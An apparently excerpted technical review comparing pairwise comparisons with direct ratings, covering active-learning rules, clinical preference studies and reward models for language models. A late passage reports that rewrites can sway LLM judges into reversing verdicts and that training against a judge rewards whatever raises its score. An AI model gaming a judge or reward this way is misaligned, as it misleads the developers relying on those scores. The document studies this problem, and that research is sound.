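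| Accuracy of one comparison | Comparisons needed | Outcomes that each one replaces |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 62 |
| 90% | 3 | 21 |
| 80% | 7 | 9 |
| 70% | 15 | 4 |
| 60% | about 65 | 1 |
| 55% | about 270 | 0.2 |

If each comparison is 80% accurate, seven comparisons give the right answer 96.7% of the time, and five fall just short, at 94.2%. With 62 comparisons, one for each outcome, an accuracy of about 60% is enough. A comparison from an expert who is right only about 60% of the time is therefore about as informative as one patient's outcome.

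The last column also gives the break-even point between the two kinds of answer. If finding an outcome in a hospital's records takes five minutes, a comparison with 80% accuracy is worth up to about 45 minutes of an expert's time. If finding an outcome means treating and following another patient, even a mediocre comparison will usually be more efficient.

These numbers do not show that experts should compare treatments instead of estimating their risks. Suppose an expert compares two treatments by privately estimating both risks and naming the higher. With normal errors, an accuracy of 80% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points in each estimate. The doctor could instead ask for the estimates, and four of each risk would give the right order 95% of the time. That is eight estimates against seven comparisons, each of which required the expert to consider two treatments.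 Nearly all of this expert's advantage over patients' outcomes comes from knowing something about the risks rather than from the form of the question. Comparisons would do better if the expert judged the difference more accurately than the two estimates imply, as people did with circles and piano notes on Mechanical Turk.

Comparisons between the outcomes of two patients have no such advantage. Suppose the doctor groups the 62 patients into 31 pairs, with one patient on each treatment, and learns only which patient in each pair fared worse, or that there was no difference. The number of pairs in which the patient on A fared worse, minus the number in which the patient on B did, equals the difference between the two counts of adverse effects. The doctor therefore reaches the same verdict as before from the same 62 patients, but no longer knows how high either risk is.

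Comparing both outcomes in the same person could be more informative if anyone could observe them. For example, if B harmed only people whom A would also harm, A would be worse in 20% of people and B in none. A single "A was worse" would then show that B is better, and 11 such comparisons would give the right answer about 96% of the time. But a patient who has taken one treatment usually cannot take the other in the same condition. An expert asked to compare the two outcomes must therefore guess the missing one, and the guess can be no better than the expert's knowledge of how the treatments work.

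### Errors that experts share

The table's most doubtful assumption is that experts err independently. Doctors read the same guidelines and may have trained at the same hospitals, so they can share a mistaken belief that A is safer, and asking more doctors does not remove that error.

Suppose again that each expert is right 80% of the time, but half of the variance in an expert's judged difference comes from an error that all the experts share. A majority vote would then be right at most about 88% of the time, however many experts voted. If a quarter of the variance is shared, the limit is about 95%, which is barely enough. Agreement among seven experts may therefore be much weaker evidence than it appears from the table. Outcomes in different patients are closer to independent, so enough of them would reveal the mistake if the records included patients on both treatments.

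The same problem arises with numerical answers. In *CANDOR*, Mandyam, Tang and colleagues (2024) consider a hospital that wants to predict how well a new treatment policy would work, using old records and clinicians' predictions for treatments patients did not receive. They note that clinicians may consistently over- or underestimate the effect of an uncommon treatment, and show that imperfect predictions can make the hospital's estimate worse than it would be without them.

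Their remedy is to use the predictions only for a first guess, then correct it with patients' actual outcomes. The weight on each outcome depends on how likely the old and new policies were to choose that treatment. If those probabilities are known, the correction cancels the clinicians' bias on average. It works only if, for every type of patient concerned, the old policy sometimes gave each treatment that the new policy would choose. The records in the treatment simulation fail this condition completely, because all patients of a given type received the same treatment. A learner with such records most needs expert answers about the treatment each type never received, but it has no outcomes for that treatment that could reveal a shared mistake in those answers.

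### Follow-up studies and real patients

Later work developed the rule for choosing questions more than the use of comparisons. *Targeted Active Learning for Bayesian Decision-Making* (Filstroff, Sundin and colleagues, 2024) describes the Type S rule as a heuristic that cannot handle more than two options. The paper's replacement rule calculates the probability πₖ that each treatment k has the best expected outcome, and measures the remaining uncertainty as −Σ πₖ log πₖ. The learner asks the question expected to reduce this uncertainty the most. The new rule avoids the problem of chance variation between patients because πₖ depends only on average outcomes, so the uncertainty falls to zero once the doctor knows that the risks are 50% and 30%.

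The tests of the new rule used ten questions and 200 random splits of each dataset. One test used the infant data with three treatment options. The other used records from 606 people with suspected knee osteoarthritis, and the decision was which of five times to choose for the next examination. The new rule improved decisions more than any alternative in both tests, and on the knee data the alternatives hardly helped. Targeted information gain, which had nearly matched the Type S rule in 2019, did poorly overall in these tests. All the answers were direct outcomes from stored or simulated data.

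Other studies also use questions about outcomes. *Enhancing Treatment Effect Estimation via Active Learning* (2025) discusses the Type S rule alongside *Causal-BALD* (2021), which assumes that a source can supply the outcome for any patient in a pool. In *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, Tang and Wiens (2023) propose asking clinicians what would have happened under another treatment, but they tested this on toy problems and a simulator. *APRIL* (2025) replaces the clinicians with large language models, on the grounds that clinicians' answers are costly and hard to collect in large numbers. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (Giordani, Even and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent work on comparisons. Its method is designed for clinicians, but its reported results use partly simulated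 data. None of these tests shows how accurately practising clinicians would compare two treatments, or how much their errors would overlap.

In *Semi-automated approaches to optimize deep brain stimulation parameters in Parkinson's disease*, Louie, Petrucci and colleagues (2021) collected such comparisons from only two patients, who had electrodes in their brains to relieve their symptoms. A robotic handle measured the stiffness of the forearm at stimulation frequencies between 10 and 185 Hz. After each change of frequency, the patient said whether the current or the previous setting was better. One Gaussian process modelled the stiffness, and another, with a probit likelihood, modelled the preferences.

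Measured stiffness was lowest at the highest frequency each patient could tolerate, 155 Hz for one and 185 Hz for the other, but in the comparisons the patients preferred frequencies between 70 and 110 Hz. Louie and colleagues observe that these were the lowest frequencies that suppressed stiffness almost completely, and suggest that the preferences also reflected side effects and other things the handle could not measure.

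## Which question to ask next

A comparison can be very informative for one pair of options and uninformative for another, and the same is true of direct answers. Whether one format is more informative than the other therefore depends on the rule for choosing questions. In the treatment experiments, for example, the Type S rule and uncertainty sampling used the same kind of answer, but recommendations improved faster with the Type S rule. Most rules for Gaussian-process models are based on information gain, and they differ mainly in what the information is about.

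### The information in a comparison

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A yes-or-no answer with probability p of "yes" has entropy

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certain answer. The obvious way to value a question is to calculate the entropy of the latent function f now and subtract its expected entropy after the answer. This is awkward for a Gaussian process, because f has infinitely many values and the learner would have to recompute the posterior for every candidate question and every possible answer.

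Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoid both problems with a standard identity. The information that an answer y gives about f equals the information that f gives about y:

H(f) − E[H(f | y)] = H(y) − E[H(y | f)].

The right-hand side contains only entropies of answers. A comparison of a and b depends on f only through the gap δ = f(a) − f(b). Suppose the current posterior for δ is normal with mean m and variance v, and the error in a judged difference has standard deviation s. Then the gain is

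h(Φ(m / √(v + s²))) − E[h(Φ(δ / s))].

The first term is the entropy of the answer now. The second is the entropy that would remain if the learner already knew the gap, so it comes entirely from the source's inconsistency. Houlsby and colleagues give a formula for the second term that is accurate to within 0.003 bits. With s = 1 and C² = (π ln 2)/2 ≈ 1.09, it is

C / √(v + C²) · exp(−m² / (2(v + C²))).

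The table applies this to four pairs of films, again with s = 1.

| Pair | Mean gap | Standard deviation of gap | Chance of choosing the first | Entropy now | Entropy if gap known | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-studied films, equally good | 0 | 0.1 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Unfamiliar films | 0 | 2 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Unfamiliar film, probably the better | 2 | 2 | 81% | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
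| Well-studied films, far apart | 3 | 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.0001 |

The answers to the first two questions are equally hard to predict, but the learner would learn more than 100 times as much from the second. It already knows that the well-studied films are about equal, so either answer would only reflect the viewer's mood. The gap between the unfamiliar films may well be large, and if it is, the viewer's choice will show which one they prefer. The learner can guess the answer to the third question four times out of five, but would still learn about 80 times as much from it as from the first.

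Uncertainty sampling uses only the first term, so it gives the first two rows the same score and ranks both above the third. This is harmless when every answer has the same amount of noise, as is often true of numerical readings. With yes-or-no answers, it can lead the learner to repeat questions that nobody answers consistently.

When v is small, the gain is approximately v·I(δ) / (2 ln 2), where I(δ) is the Fisher information in one comparison. A question is therefore valuable when the learner is unsure of the gap and the answer depends strongly on it.

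The information-gain rule also spares the person some effort. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), a robotics paper, observes that the rule favours questions whose answers the robot cannot predict but the person can give easily. An older approach, volume removal, could ask someone to compare a robot movement with itself. The person could only answer at random, so the question would have zero information gain.

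In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) tested the rule with ten people who taught a robot arm a version of mini-golf. Each person privately gave eight targets different scores, then compared pairs of shots. After 15 comparisons chosen by information gain, the model predicted 74% of answers to random test questions, against 62% after 15 random comparisons. People also rated the robot's final shot higher (6.9 out of 9, against 5.1). Each person answered only five test questions, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026), which adjusts vibration feedback to a user's taste, uses essentially the same formula. Its users also report their confidence, but this isn't available before they answer, so the method assumes a fixed noise level when choosing the next pair.

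### Four things to learn about

Houlsby and colleagues call their rule Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD. It measures information about the whole latent function, which is suitable when the function's intended use is still undecided, but much of that information may be useless once the use is known.

Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, give an extreme example. A learner with the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²) wants to predict a function between x = 0 and x = 1. If it takes ten readings at x = 10, 20, …, 100, each with an error variance of 1, it gains half a bit from each, five bits in total. But the covariance between the nearest reading and the nearest point of interest is exp(−81), so it learns almost nothing about the function between 0 and 1. A single reading at x = 0.5 would reduce the variance at x = 0 by 30%. By adding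 more widely spaced readings, the learner can gain unlimited information about the function and almost none about the values it needs. In their experiments, BALD made worse predictions as the pool of candidate questions grew, because larger pools contained more obscure inputs.

Raters' offsets cause a similar problem. Suppose an option's value has variance 1, a rating has error variance 1, and a new rater's offset has a standard deviation of 1.5. The rating gives 1.04 bits about the value and the offset together, but only 0.19 bits about the value. A rule that counts both would keep selecting new raters to measure how strict they are. Houlsby and colleagues handle this by averaging over nuisance quantities, so that the gain includes only information about the quantities of interest.

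Expected predictive information gain (EPIG) measures how much information the answer to a candidate question would give about the answers to other questions. Bickford Smith and colleagues specify the questions that matter, such as comparisons between films a viewer is likely to watch, and average the information gain over them. EPIG often led to better predictions than BALD, especially when most of the pool was irrelevant. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces the underlying idea to work by David MacKay in 1992.

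A learner may only want to find the best option. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (González, Dai and colleagues, 2017) developed rules for finding it from comparisons alone. Suppose hearing-aid setting A leads. Setting B is an estimated 0.2 units behind A, with a standard deviation of 0.71, and the little-tested setting C is an estimated 3 units behind A, with a standard deviation of 2. With s = 1, comparing A with C gives 0.25 bits about the latent function and comparing A with B gives 0.17, so BALD picks C, even though B is more likely to be better than A.

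The knowledge gradient instead measures how much the answer should raise the expected value of the setting the learner will recommend. This is 0.07 units for the comparison with B but only 0.02 for the comparison with C, because C has little chance of being best. Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*, derived an exact formula for this quantity when the questions are comparisons, which researchers had considered intractable. Their rule often beat existing ones on benchmark problems, though they describe a case where it does poorly.

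More generally, the target can be any decision. *Targeted Active Learning for Probabilistic Models* (Tosh, Tec and Tansey, 2022) presents a method that lets a scientist specify how much it would matter to act on one model of the data if another were true. The method then favours experiments that rule out the models whose differences matter. On data from a large cancer drug screen, it accurately identified the effective drugs from 10% of the experiments. The Type S rule and its successor by Filstroff and colleagues also target decisions.

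### Aiming comparisons at a treatment effect

Drugs for Parkinson's disease can improve one symptom and worsen another. Patient records may show how each drug changes each symptom, but not whether the trade-off is worthwhile. Giordani and colleagues propose to learn this from clinicians. A clinician sees the patient's age group, sex and disease duration, and two outcome profiles, each with scores for 13 symptoms and complications. The clinician picks the better profile without knowing which drug produced it.

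Sundin and colleagues needed an expert who knew which treatment carried the lower risk. Here the clinician makes only a value judgment, and the facts about the drugs come from the records, which must therefore be good. Giordani and colleagues assume that patients of every type had some chance of receiving each drug, and that the recorded characteristics account for doctors' choices.

A Gaussian process models the utility of each profile, and the clinician's answers follow the probit model with noise λ. The treatment effect, Ψ, is the average probability that a clinician prefers the outcome of a patient on a dopamine agonist to that of a similar patient on levodopa. A value above 50% favours the agonist.

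This definition measures how often one drug's outcome is preferred but gives little weight to how much better it is. If noise is small, a drug that produces a slightly better outcome in 60% of pairs and a disastrous one in 40% has a Ψ of about 60%, so the rule recommends it. The utility function contains some information about the size of these differences, but Ψ discards most of it.

To choose the next comparison, the learner needs to know how Ψ and the candidate gap vary together under the posterior. This is difficult because Ψ is an average of probit curves, one for each pair of patients. Giordani and colleagues replace each curve with its tangent at the current estimate:

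Ψ ≈ current estimate + average of α · (gap − expected gap), where α = φ(expected gap / λ) / λ.

Suppose λ is 1 and there are two pairs, with expected gaps of 0 and 2. Their weights α are 0.40 and 0.05, so Ψ depends mostly on the pair that is hard to rank. If both gaps are 0.3 larger than expected, the tangents give a Ψ of 80.7%, and the exact figure is 80.4%. The approximation can be poor in early rounds. The published bound on its average error is 0.12 when the gaps have a variance of λ², but 1.2 when their variance is ten times as large, which exceeds the whole range of Ψ. The tangents affect only the choice of questions, because the final estimate of Ψ uses the original curves.

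With this approximation, Ψ and the candidate gap are jointly normal. Let ρ be their correlation. Knowing Ψ would remove a share ρ² of the gap's variance v, and the rest acts like extra noise. With Z a standard normal variable, the gain becomes

h(Φ(m / √(v + λ²))) − E[h(Φ((m + ρ√v · Z) / √(λ² + (1 − ρ²)v)))].

When ρ = 1, this is the BALD formula. For the two unfamiliar films in the earlier table, the gain is 0.54 bits when ρ² = 1, 0.21 bits when ρ² = 0.5, and zero when ρ² = 0.

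Giordani and colleagues give an example of a question whose answer is uncertain but gives no information about Ψ. Utility is θ₁ × mobility + θ₂ × pain relief, and the learner knows neither weight. In half of the relevant pairs, the treated patient has one more point on both. In the other half, the treated patient has one more point of mobility and one less of pain relief. Suppose a clinician is asked to compare two profiles that differ by one point of pain relief. If θ₁, θ₂ and the noise have mean 0 and variance 1, the answer gives 0.28 bits about the utility function, so BALD gives the question a positive score. EPIG does too, because the answer gives 0.05 bits about the answer for either kind of pair. But a higher θ₂ raises the preference for treatment in one half of the pairs and lowers it equally in the other half, so the answer gives no information about Ψ. An equivalent question about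 mobility gives 0.28 bits about Ψ.

The same question can become valuable later. Once the learner's estimates of both weights are about 1, it predicts with high confidence that the treated outcome is better in the first half of the pairs, but its predictions for the second half are uncertain. The second half then has a much larger weight α than the first, so the effects of θ₂ no longer cancel and pain relief matters.

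### Results with a simulated clinician

Giordani and colleagues tested their rule on 2,000 simulated patients based on a real Parkinson's cohort. The questions came from a pool of 1.37 million pairs of real outcome profiles. In the "tiny" version, the two drugs had nearly the same outcomes. In the "mild" version, the agonist improved tremor by one point but worsened cognition by 0.3 to 2.3 points, depending on the patient's age and time since treatment began. The "strong" version doubled both changes.

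Every method started with the same 20 random comparisons and used the same Gaussian-process model. The table shows the mean squared error in Ψ after 80 and 150 comparisons, multiplied by 1,000 and averaged over 15 repetitions.

| Treatment effect | Random questions | BALD | EPIG | Rule aimed at Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2.9 / 2.5 | 1.3 / 0.3 | 1.1 / 0.4 | 1.3 / 0.4 |
| Mild | 10.6 / 4.7 | 8.7 / 1.7 | 5.3 / 0.4 | 2.4 / 0.3 |
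| Strong | 24.3 / 11.3 | 18.3 / 3.4 | 6.6 / 0.6 | 1.3 / 0.4 |

When the effect was strong, typical errors in Ψ after 80 comparisons were about 4 percentage points for the targeted rule, 8 for EPIG and 14 for BALD. The regret from choosing the wrong drug, which gives more weight to clear-cut cases, was 0.003, 0.024 and 0.053 respectively. When the effect was tiny, the three rules tied. After 150 comparisons, EPIG did nearly as well as the targeted rule in every setting, so the targeted rule mainly helps when clinicians have little time.

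An ordinary accuracy test would not have shown this advantage. With a mild effect, the targeted rule and EPIG predicted the clinician's answers to new comparisons with accuracies within one percentage point of each other. From 80 comparisons on, BALD was at most one point behind. But between 40 and 120 comparisons, the errors in Ψ differed by factors of two to five.

Part of the gap between EPIG and the targeted rule may come from how precisely each was calculated. Both rules used target patients and outcomes drawn at random in every round. For the last step of calculating the information gain, the targeted rule used a deterministic formula, while EPIG used further random sampling. This probably added little noise, because each EPIG score was an average over 200 target questions.

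The simulated clinician was also far more consistent than a real one is likely to be. With the published weights and noise level, it picked the better profile more than 99% of the time when two profiles differed by one point on a single symptom. Its choices followed the noise model that the learner assumed, and the simulation did not include disagreement between clinicians. The learner received the outcomes of similar patients under both drugs, which real records cannot contain, and the true Ψ was calculated from the same outcomes. The reported errors therefore come only from learning the preferences, and in practice errors in the records would add to them.

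### Choosing the format as well as the pair

The learner can use the same calculation to decide whether to ask for a comparison or a direct answer. It finds the best question in each format, divides each question's expected gain by the time, effort or money needed to answer it, and asks the one with the higher ratio.

Suppose the log-odds of harm under treatments A and B have independent priors with mean 0 and variance 1. An expert can estimate the log-odds for A in two minutes, with an error variance of 1. Comparing A with B takes three minutes, and the error in the judged difference also has a variance of 1. Which question is better depends on what the doctor wants to know.

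| Target | Gain from estimate | Gain from comparison | Estimate, bits per minute | Comparison, bits per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both log-odds | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| The log-odds for A | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Which treatment is riskier | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

A doctor choosing between A and B should ask for the comparison unless it takes more than about 2.3 times as long as the estimate. A doctor who needs to know whether A is safe enough should ask for the estimate. BALD corresponds to the first row, so it would select the estimate even if the doctor only had to decide which treatment to give.

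The expert's noise matters just as much. If the expert compares the treatments by privately estimating both, the comparison has an error variance of 2, and its gain in the last row falls to 0.19 bits. The two formats then tie at 0.06 bits per minute.

Roboticists have used this approach to choose between comparisons and demonstrations, in which a person shows the robot what to do. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) proposes asking for whichever type of feedback has the highest expected information gain. In its experiment, demonstrations were best at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were best later for fine-tuning. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) also recommends starting with demonstrations, and proves that no other order is expected to teach the robot more if it chooses its comparisons by information gain.

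The ranking of question formats can change when people make more mistakes. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds that demonstrations are most informative when people are highly consistent, while comparisons gain an advantage when people are noisier. Someone giving a demonstration chooses among all possible movements, rather than between the two options in a comparison, so a careless choice is likely to be uninformative. A learner therefore needs a separate noise estimate for each format to choose well between them.

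*INQUIRE*, by Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, lets a robot choose both the type of question and its content, with costs that the user can set. It was more robust across tasks than earlier methods. One baseline in *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) also weighs what the robot would learn from a preference or a demonstration against its cost, but it needs a scale factor to put the two in the same units. Dividing the gain by the cost avoids that factor.

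Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence, in *Beyond Labels*, that the time people take to answer can change which question is best to ask. Their learner used a linear model to tell positive words from negative ones. It could ask a person to label one word, to pick and label the most positive or most negative of several words, or to rank several words and mark where the positive ones end. They measured answer times with people, then simulated the answers from an existing set of word ratings. The last column multiplies the published times by the number of answers.

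| Question | Seconds per answer | Answers needed for 75% accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick one of four and label it | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four and mark the boundary | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking four needs by far the fewest answers, but picking one of four takes slightly less time overall. Choosing questions by expected bits per second cut the learning time by more than 57% compared with labels alone. Always picking one of four would save 47% and always ranking four would save 42%, based on the figures in the table.

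Both of the faster formats combine a comparison with a direct answer, so the result supports combining the two more than using comparisons alone. It also depends on the options being quick to read. In the picking task, each extra word added only 0.63 seconds. If the options were essays, each extra one could add several minutes, and a single label might again give the most information per minute.

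## Comparisons and ratings in training and judging language models

Developers of language models probably collect more comparisons than anyone else. A person reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better response. The developer then trains a reward model, usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number r(x, y) for response y to prompt x. Training minimises

−ln σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

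where σ is the logistic function, y⁺ is the response the person chose and y⁻ is the other one. This is the Bradley-Terry model with a neural network as the latent function. If the two responses score the same, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen response leads by 2, and rises to 2.13 if it trails by 2. Afterwards the developer adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher.

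Paul Christiano and colleagues introduced this way of training on comparisons in 2017. According to Whitfill and Slocum, they and later researchers avoided scores because they expected people to find scoring hard and to do it noisily and inconsistently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says comparisons are still common for the more practical reason that they are simple and fit existing models of choice. Developers often ignore the strength of a preference even when they have data on it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an early project that collected answers on an eight-point scale and then trained its reward model only on which response won.

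### The same responses, rated and compared

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected ratings and comparisons independently for the same responses. Alpaca-7B, a small language model, wrote five responses to each of about 5,200 instructions. People and GPT-3.5 rated single responses from 1 to 7 and compared pairs, with "equal" allowed. The two formats disagreed about 60% of the time, though the full breakdown looks less dramatic.

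| Verdicts from ratings and from comparisons | People, 500 pairs | GPT-3.5, 42,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Most of the disagreements are ties in one format but not in the other, which is unsurprising when a seven-point scale is used to distinguish responses of similar quality.

People also disagree within one format. Bansal and colleagues checked a fourth person's comparisons against the majority of three others and found 62.7% agreement, counting a tie on one side as half an agreement. Scored the same way, people's ratings and comparisons agree 63.1% of the time, so changing the format altered the verdict about as much as changing the person did. Both figures are low, since random answers with as many ties would score about 55%. This comparison could understate the effect of format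 if the verdicts in the table pool several people, because pooled verdicts should be steadier than one person's.

The paper's explanation is that people attend to different qualities when rating responses than when comparing them, but its examples don't settle which qualities. According to the abstract, people rate dense responses higher but put accuracy first when they compare responses. But in one case discussed in the text, raters penalised a response for being dense, while people comparing responses preferred it for its density.

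Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. Each model picked the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 new instructions, and people compared the picks with responses from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. A random Alpaca response won 33.9% of the time, the ratings model's pick 39.2% and the comparisons model's pick 45.1%. When people rated the responses instead, the ratings model's picks beat the random choice by 5.0 points and the comparisons model's by 4.3.

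The results suggest that the reward model trained on comparisons did better when people compared responses, but ratings showed no clear difference between the two models. Bansal and colleagues conclude that each way of judging favours the reward model trained in the same format. For ratings, that conclusion relies on a difference of 0.7 points, and each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points.

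The comparisons also cost more. GPT-3.5's 24,600 ratings cost $150, and its 46,500 comparisons cost $600, partly because it judged each pair in both orders. Nearly half the comparisons were ties, which the reward model could not use, so only about 25,000 were left, roughly the number of ratings.

### Reward models trained on matched data

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) provides a cleaner test. It describes a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA in which annotators read a prompt and two responses and rated each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities. In the same sitting, they said which response was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both responses but could not declare a tie.

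The two formats agreed far more closely here than in Bansal and colleagues' data. Preferences correlated at 0.90 with differences in helpfulness ratings. Part of this agreement comes from the procedure, since someone who has just rated one response 4 and the other 2 is unlikely to prefer the one rated 2. The comparisons still added detail, as 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings had a consistent winner.

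Wang and colleagues trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the model has to score the better of two responses higher. They used the comparisons in three ways. The first used only which response was preferred. The second required a larger gap in reward for a stronger preference. The third multiplied the loss by the strength of the preference, so a "much better" counted three times as much as a "slightly better".

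| How the comparisons entered | Comparisons alone | Helpfulness ratings first, then comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Direction only | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Strength as a required gap | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Strength as a weight | 92.7 | 93.7 |

A model trained on the helpfulness ratings alone scored 93.0. Each figure has a standard error of about half a point, so the ratings and the best use of comparisons are effectively tied. That is a fairly good result for ratings, because RewardBench consists of comparisons.

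Using both formats gave the highest score, but only the weighted version improved on ratings alone, and the gain was small (93.7 against 93.0). Pushing the model's weights beyond their trained values raised the score to 94.1 after a search over 28 settings. The combined model learned from both sets of answers, so the experiment does not show whether spending the same effort on more ratings would have done as well.

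The models also differ in what their scores mean, which the accuracy figures don't measure. A ratings model's scores usually stay between 0 and 4, and a 4 means "perfectly helpful". The best model trained with comparisons gave rewards between −33.5 and 2.7. Because comparisons leave the overall level of the rewards undetermined, a reward means something only relative to those of other responses to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend ratings models for filtering training data, where a developer may want to discard everything below a fixed standard.

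The level of the scores may also matter when developers choose which comparisons to train on. *AIR* (2025), a study of preference datasets, sorted pairs by the score of the better response while controlling the score gap within each pair. Models trained on high-scoring pairs, such as a 9 against a 7, did 9.35 points better overall than models trained on low-scoring pairs, such as a 3 against a 1. If that holds generally, ratings are useful for selecting comparisons even when training uses only the winner.

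*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) found a much weaker effect. With one base model, training on 2,000 pairs of good responses gave a win rate of 6.3%, compared with 7.6% for 2,000 pairs of bad ones. With another, the good pairs gave 2.4% and the bad pairs 1.9%. But the two responses in every pair had identical scores, which left little for any model to learn, so this test could easily miss an effect that wider score gaps would reveal.

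### Language models as raters

Many developers now use language models in place of human annotators because the models are cheaper, but they make different mistakes. In Wang and colleagues' data, people preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Part of that gap may reflect quality rather than position, because stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Wang and colleagues cite position effects of 25% to 75% for GPT-4 and Claude as judges.

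*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether style sways judges more when they compare responses or when they rate each one separately. Four open-weight models judged pairs of chatbot responses. Another model then rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions not to change the facts, and the judges evaluated the pair again. The loser became the winner in about 35% of cases when the judges compared the two responses, but in only 9% when they scored each response separately from 1 to 7. All three styles had similar effects, and the larger judges were about as easy to sway as the smaller ones.

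Part of this gap may arise because the scores rarely distinguish between responses. In a second test, both responses followed every formatting instruction, so a tie was correct. The judges gave equal scores 85–93% of the time but called a tie in only 2–7% of comparisons. Scoring was more often correct on this test, but a judge that gives most responses the same score will also rarely reverse its judgment when the responses are changed. Some reversals may also have been right, if the rewriting made the losing response clearer.

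Tripathi and colleagues have better evidence from pairs in which one response broke one, two or three of the formatting instructions. When the tone was unchanged, the judges generally identified the better response whether they compared the responses or scored them, especially when the other response had broken several instructions. When the faulty response was made more assertive, accuracy dropped sharply for comparisons but stayed about the same for scores. So the scores were sensitive enough to reflect real faults, and the change in tone had little effect on them. Only the two larger judges were tested this way, and all four judges date from 2024, so today's models may behave differently.

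The same paper found that Llama-3 judges were sometimes inconsistent across three responses, preferring A to B and B to C but not A to C. This happened in 10.8% of cases with the smaller model and 7.6% with the larger. Noise alone could produce some of these inconsistencies, but any that persist would violate the assumption that each response has a single latent value.

### Pairwise judging of news posts

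A more recent study, *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), favours comparisons. Shi and colleagues had language models predict how particular British readers would react to screenshots of news posts. The readers had rated, from 1 to 7, how positive, how calm or activated, and how in control they felt. The models saw the screenshot and a profile of the reader, and either predicted a rating directly or compared two cases, such as two posts for the same reader or two readers of the same post. Shi and colleagues turned the comparisons into a scale with Elo ratings, the system used in chess.

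The table shows how often each method put two cases in the same order as the readers' own ratings, with ties counting as half.

| Method | Activation | Control | Positivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, direct | 68.3% | 70.6% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5.4, comparing | 70.1% | 74.6% | 77.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, direct | 68.5% | 69.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, comparing | 70.6% | 73.8% | 76.5% |
| Five models comparing | 70.6% | 75.2% | 78.5% |

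Shi and colleagues report that comparing beat direct scoring by 2.0 to 5.6 points, but they used a panel of five models for comparing and only one model for scoring. When the same model does both, the advantage of comparing ranges from 0.04 to 4.2 points and averages 2.3. Using the panel adds about one more point. They do not report an average of five models' direct scores, which would have been the fair baseline for the panel.

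The remaining 2.3-point advantage still combines the effects of the format and the amount of work. Each model made 232,009 comparisons to place 4,926 cases, or about 47 per case, while direct scoring needed one rating per case. The seven-point scale also produces many ties. If a fifth of the pairs were tied, and a finer scale could order 60% of those correctly, agreement would rise by two points without any comparisons. Averaging direct scores over several prompts or models would produce fractional scores and show how much of the advantage comes from comparing.

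The results of the two studies are compatible because the responses in Tripathi and colleagues' tests had been deliberately changed to appeal to the judge, while nobody had written the news posts to impress a language model. Training against a judge creates similar pressure, since the language model learns whatever raises its score. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a commercial chatbot that is trained against a model that scores responses one at a time. To address this pressure, its progress is checked with both that model and another that reads two responses together, since a trick that works on one may not work on the other.

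Both of those models learned from comparisons, so a trained model need not judge in the same format that people answer in. Wang and colleagues' results support choosing the two formats separately. A model trained to read two responses and name the better one scored at most 90.0 on RewardBench, while models that learned from the same annotators' comparisons to score single responses reached 91.5 to 92.7.

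Shi and colleagues also produced a direct scorer by training a smaller model on the order that the comparisons produced, so that it could score a new case in one step. On a separate dataset of harmfulness ratings, its average error was 0.166 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.164 for a model trained on people's ratings. For the news posts, they used 600 human ratings to calibrate the thresholds between points on the scale, so the level there also came from direct answers.

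### Choosing which responses people compare

A language model can write any number of responses, so a developer can choose which pairs to show people. Exact Gaussian-process inference would take a lot of computation for hundreds of thousands of long texts, but modelling uncertainty only in the last layer of a reward model takes less. The rest of the network turns a response into a list of features φ, and the reward is a weighted sum β · φ. Giving the weights β a Gaussian prior makes the reward a Gaussian process whose kernel is proportional to φ · φ′, where φ′ is the feature list of a second response. The similarity between responses therefore depends on the network's features, and the uncertainty about the reward comes from uncertainty about β.

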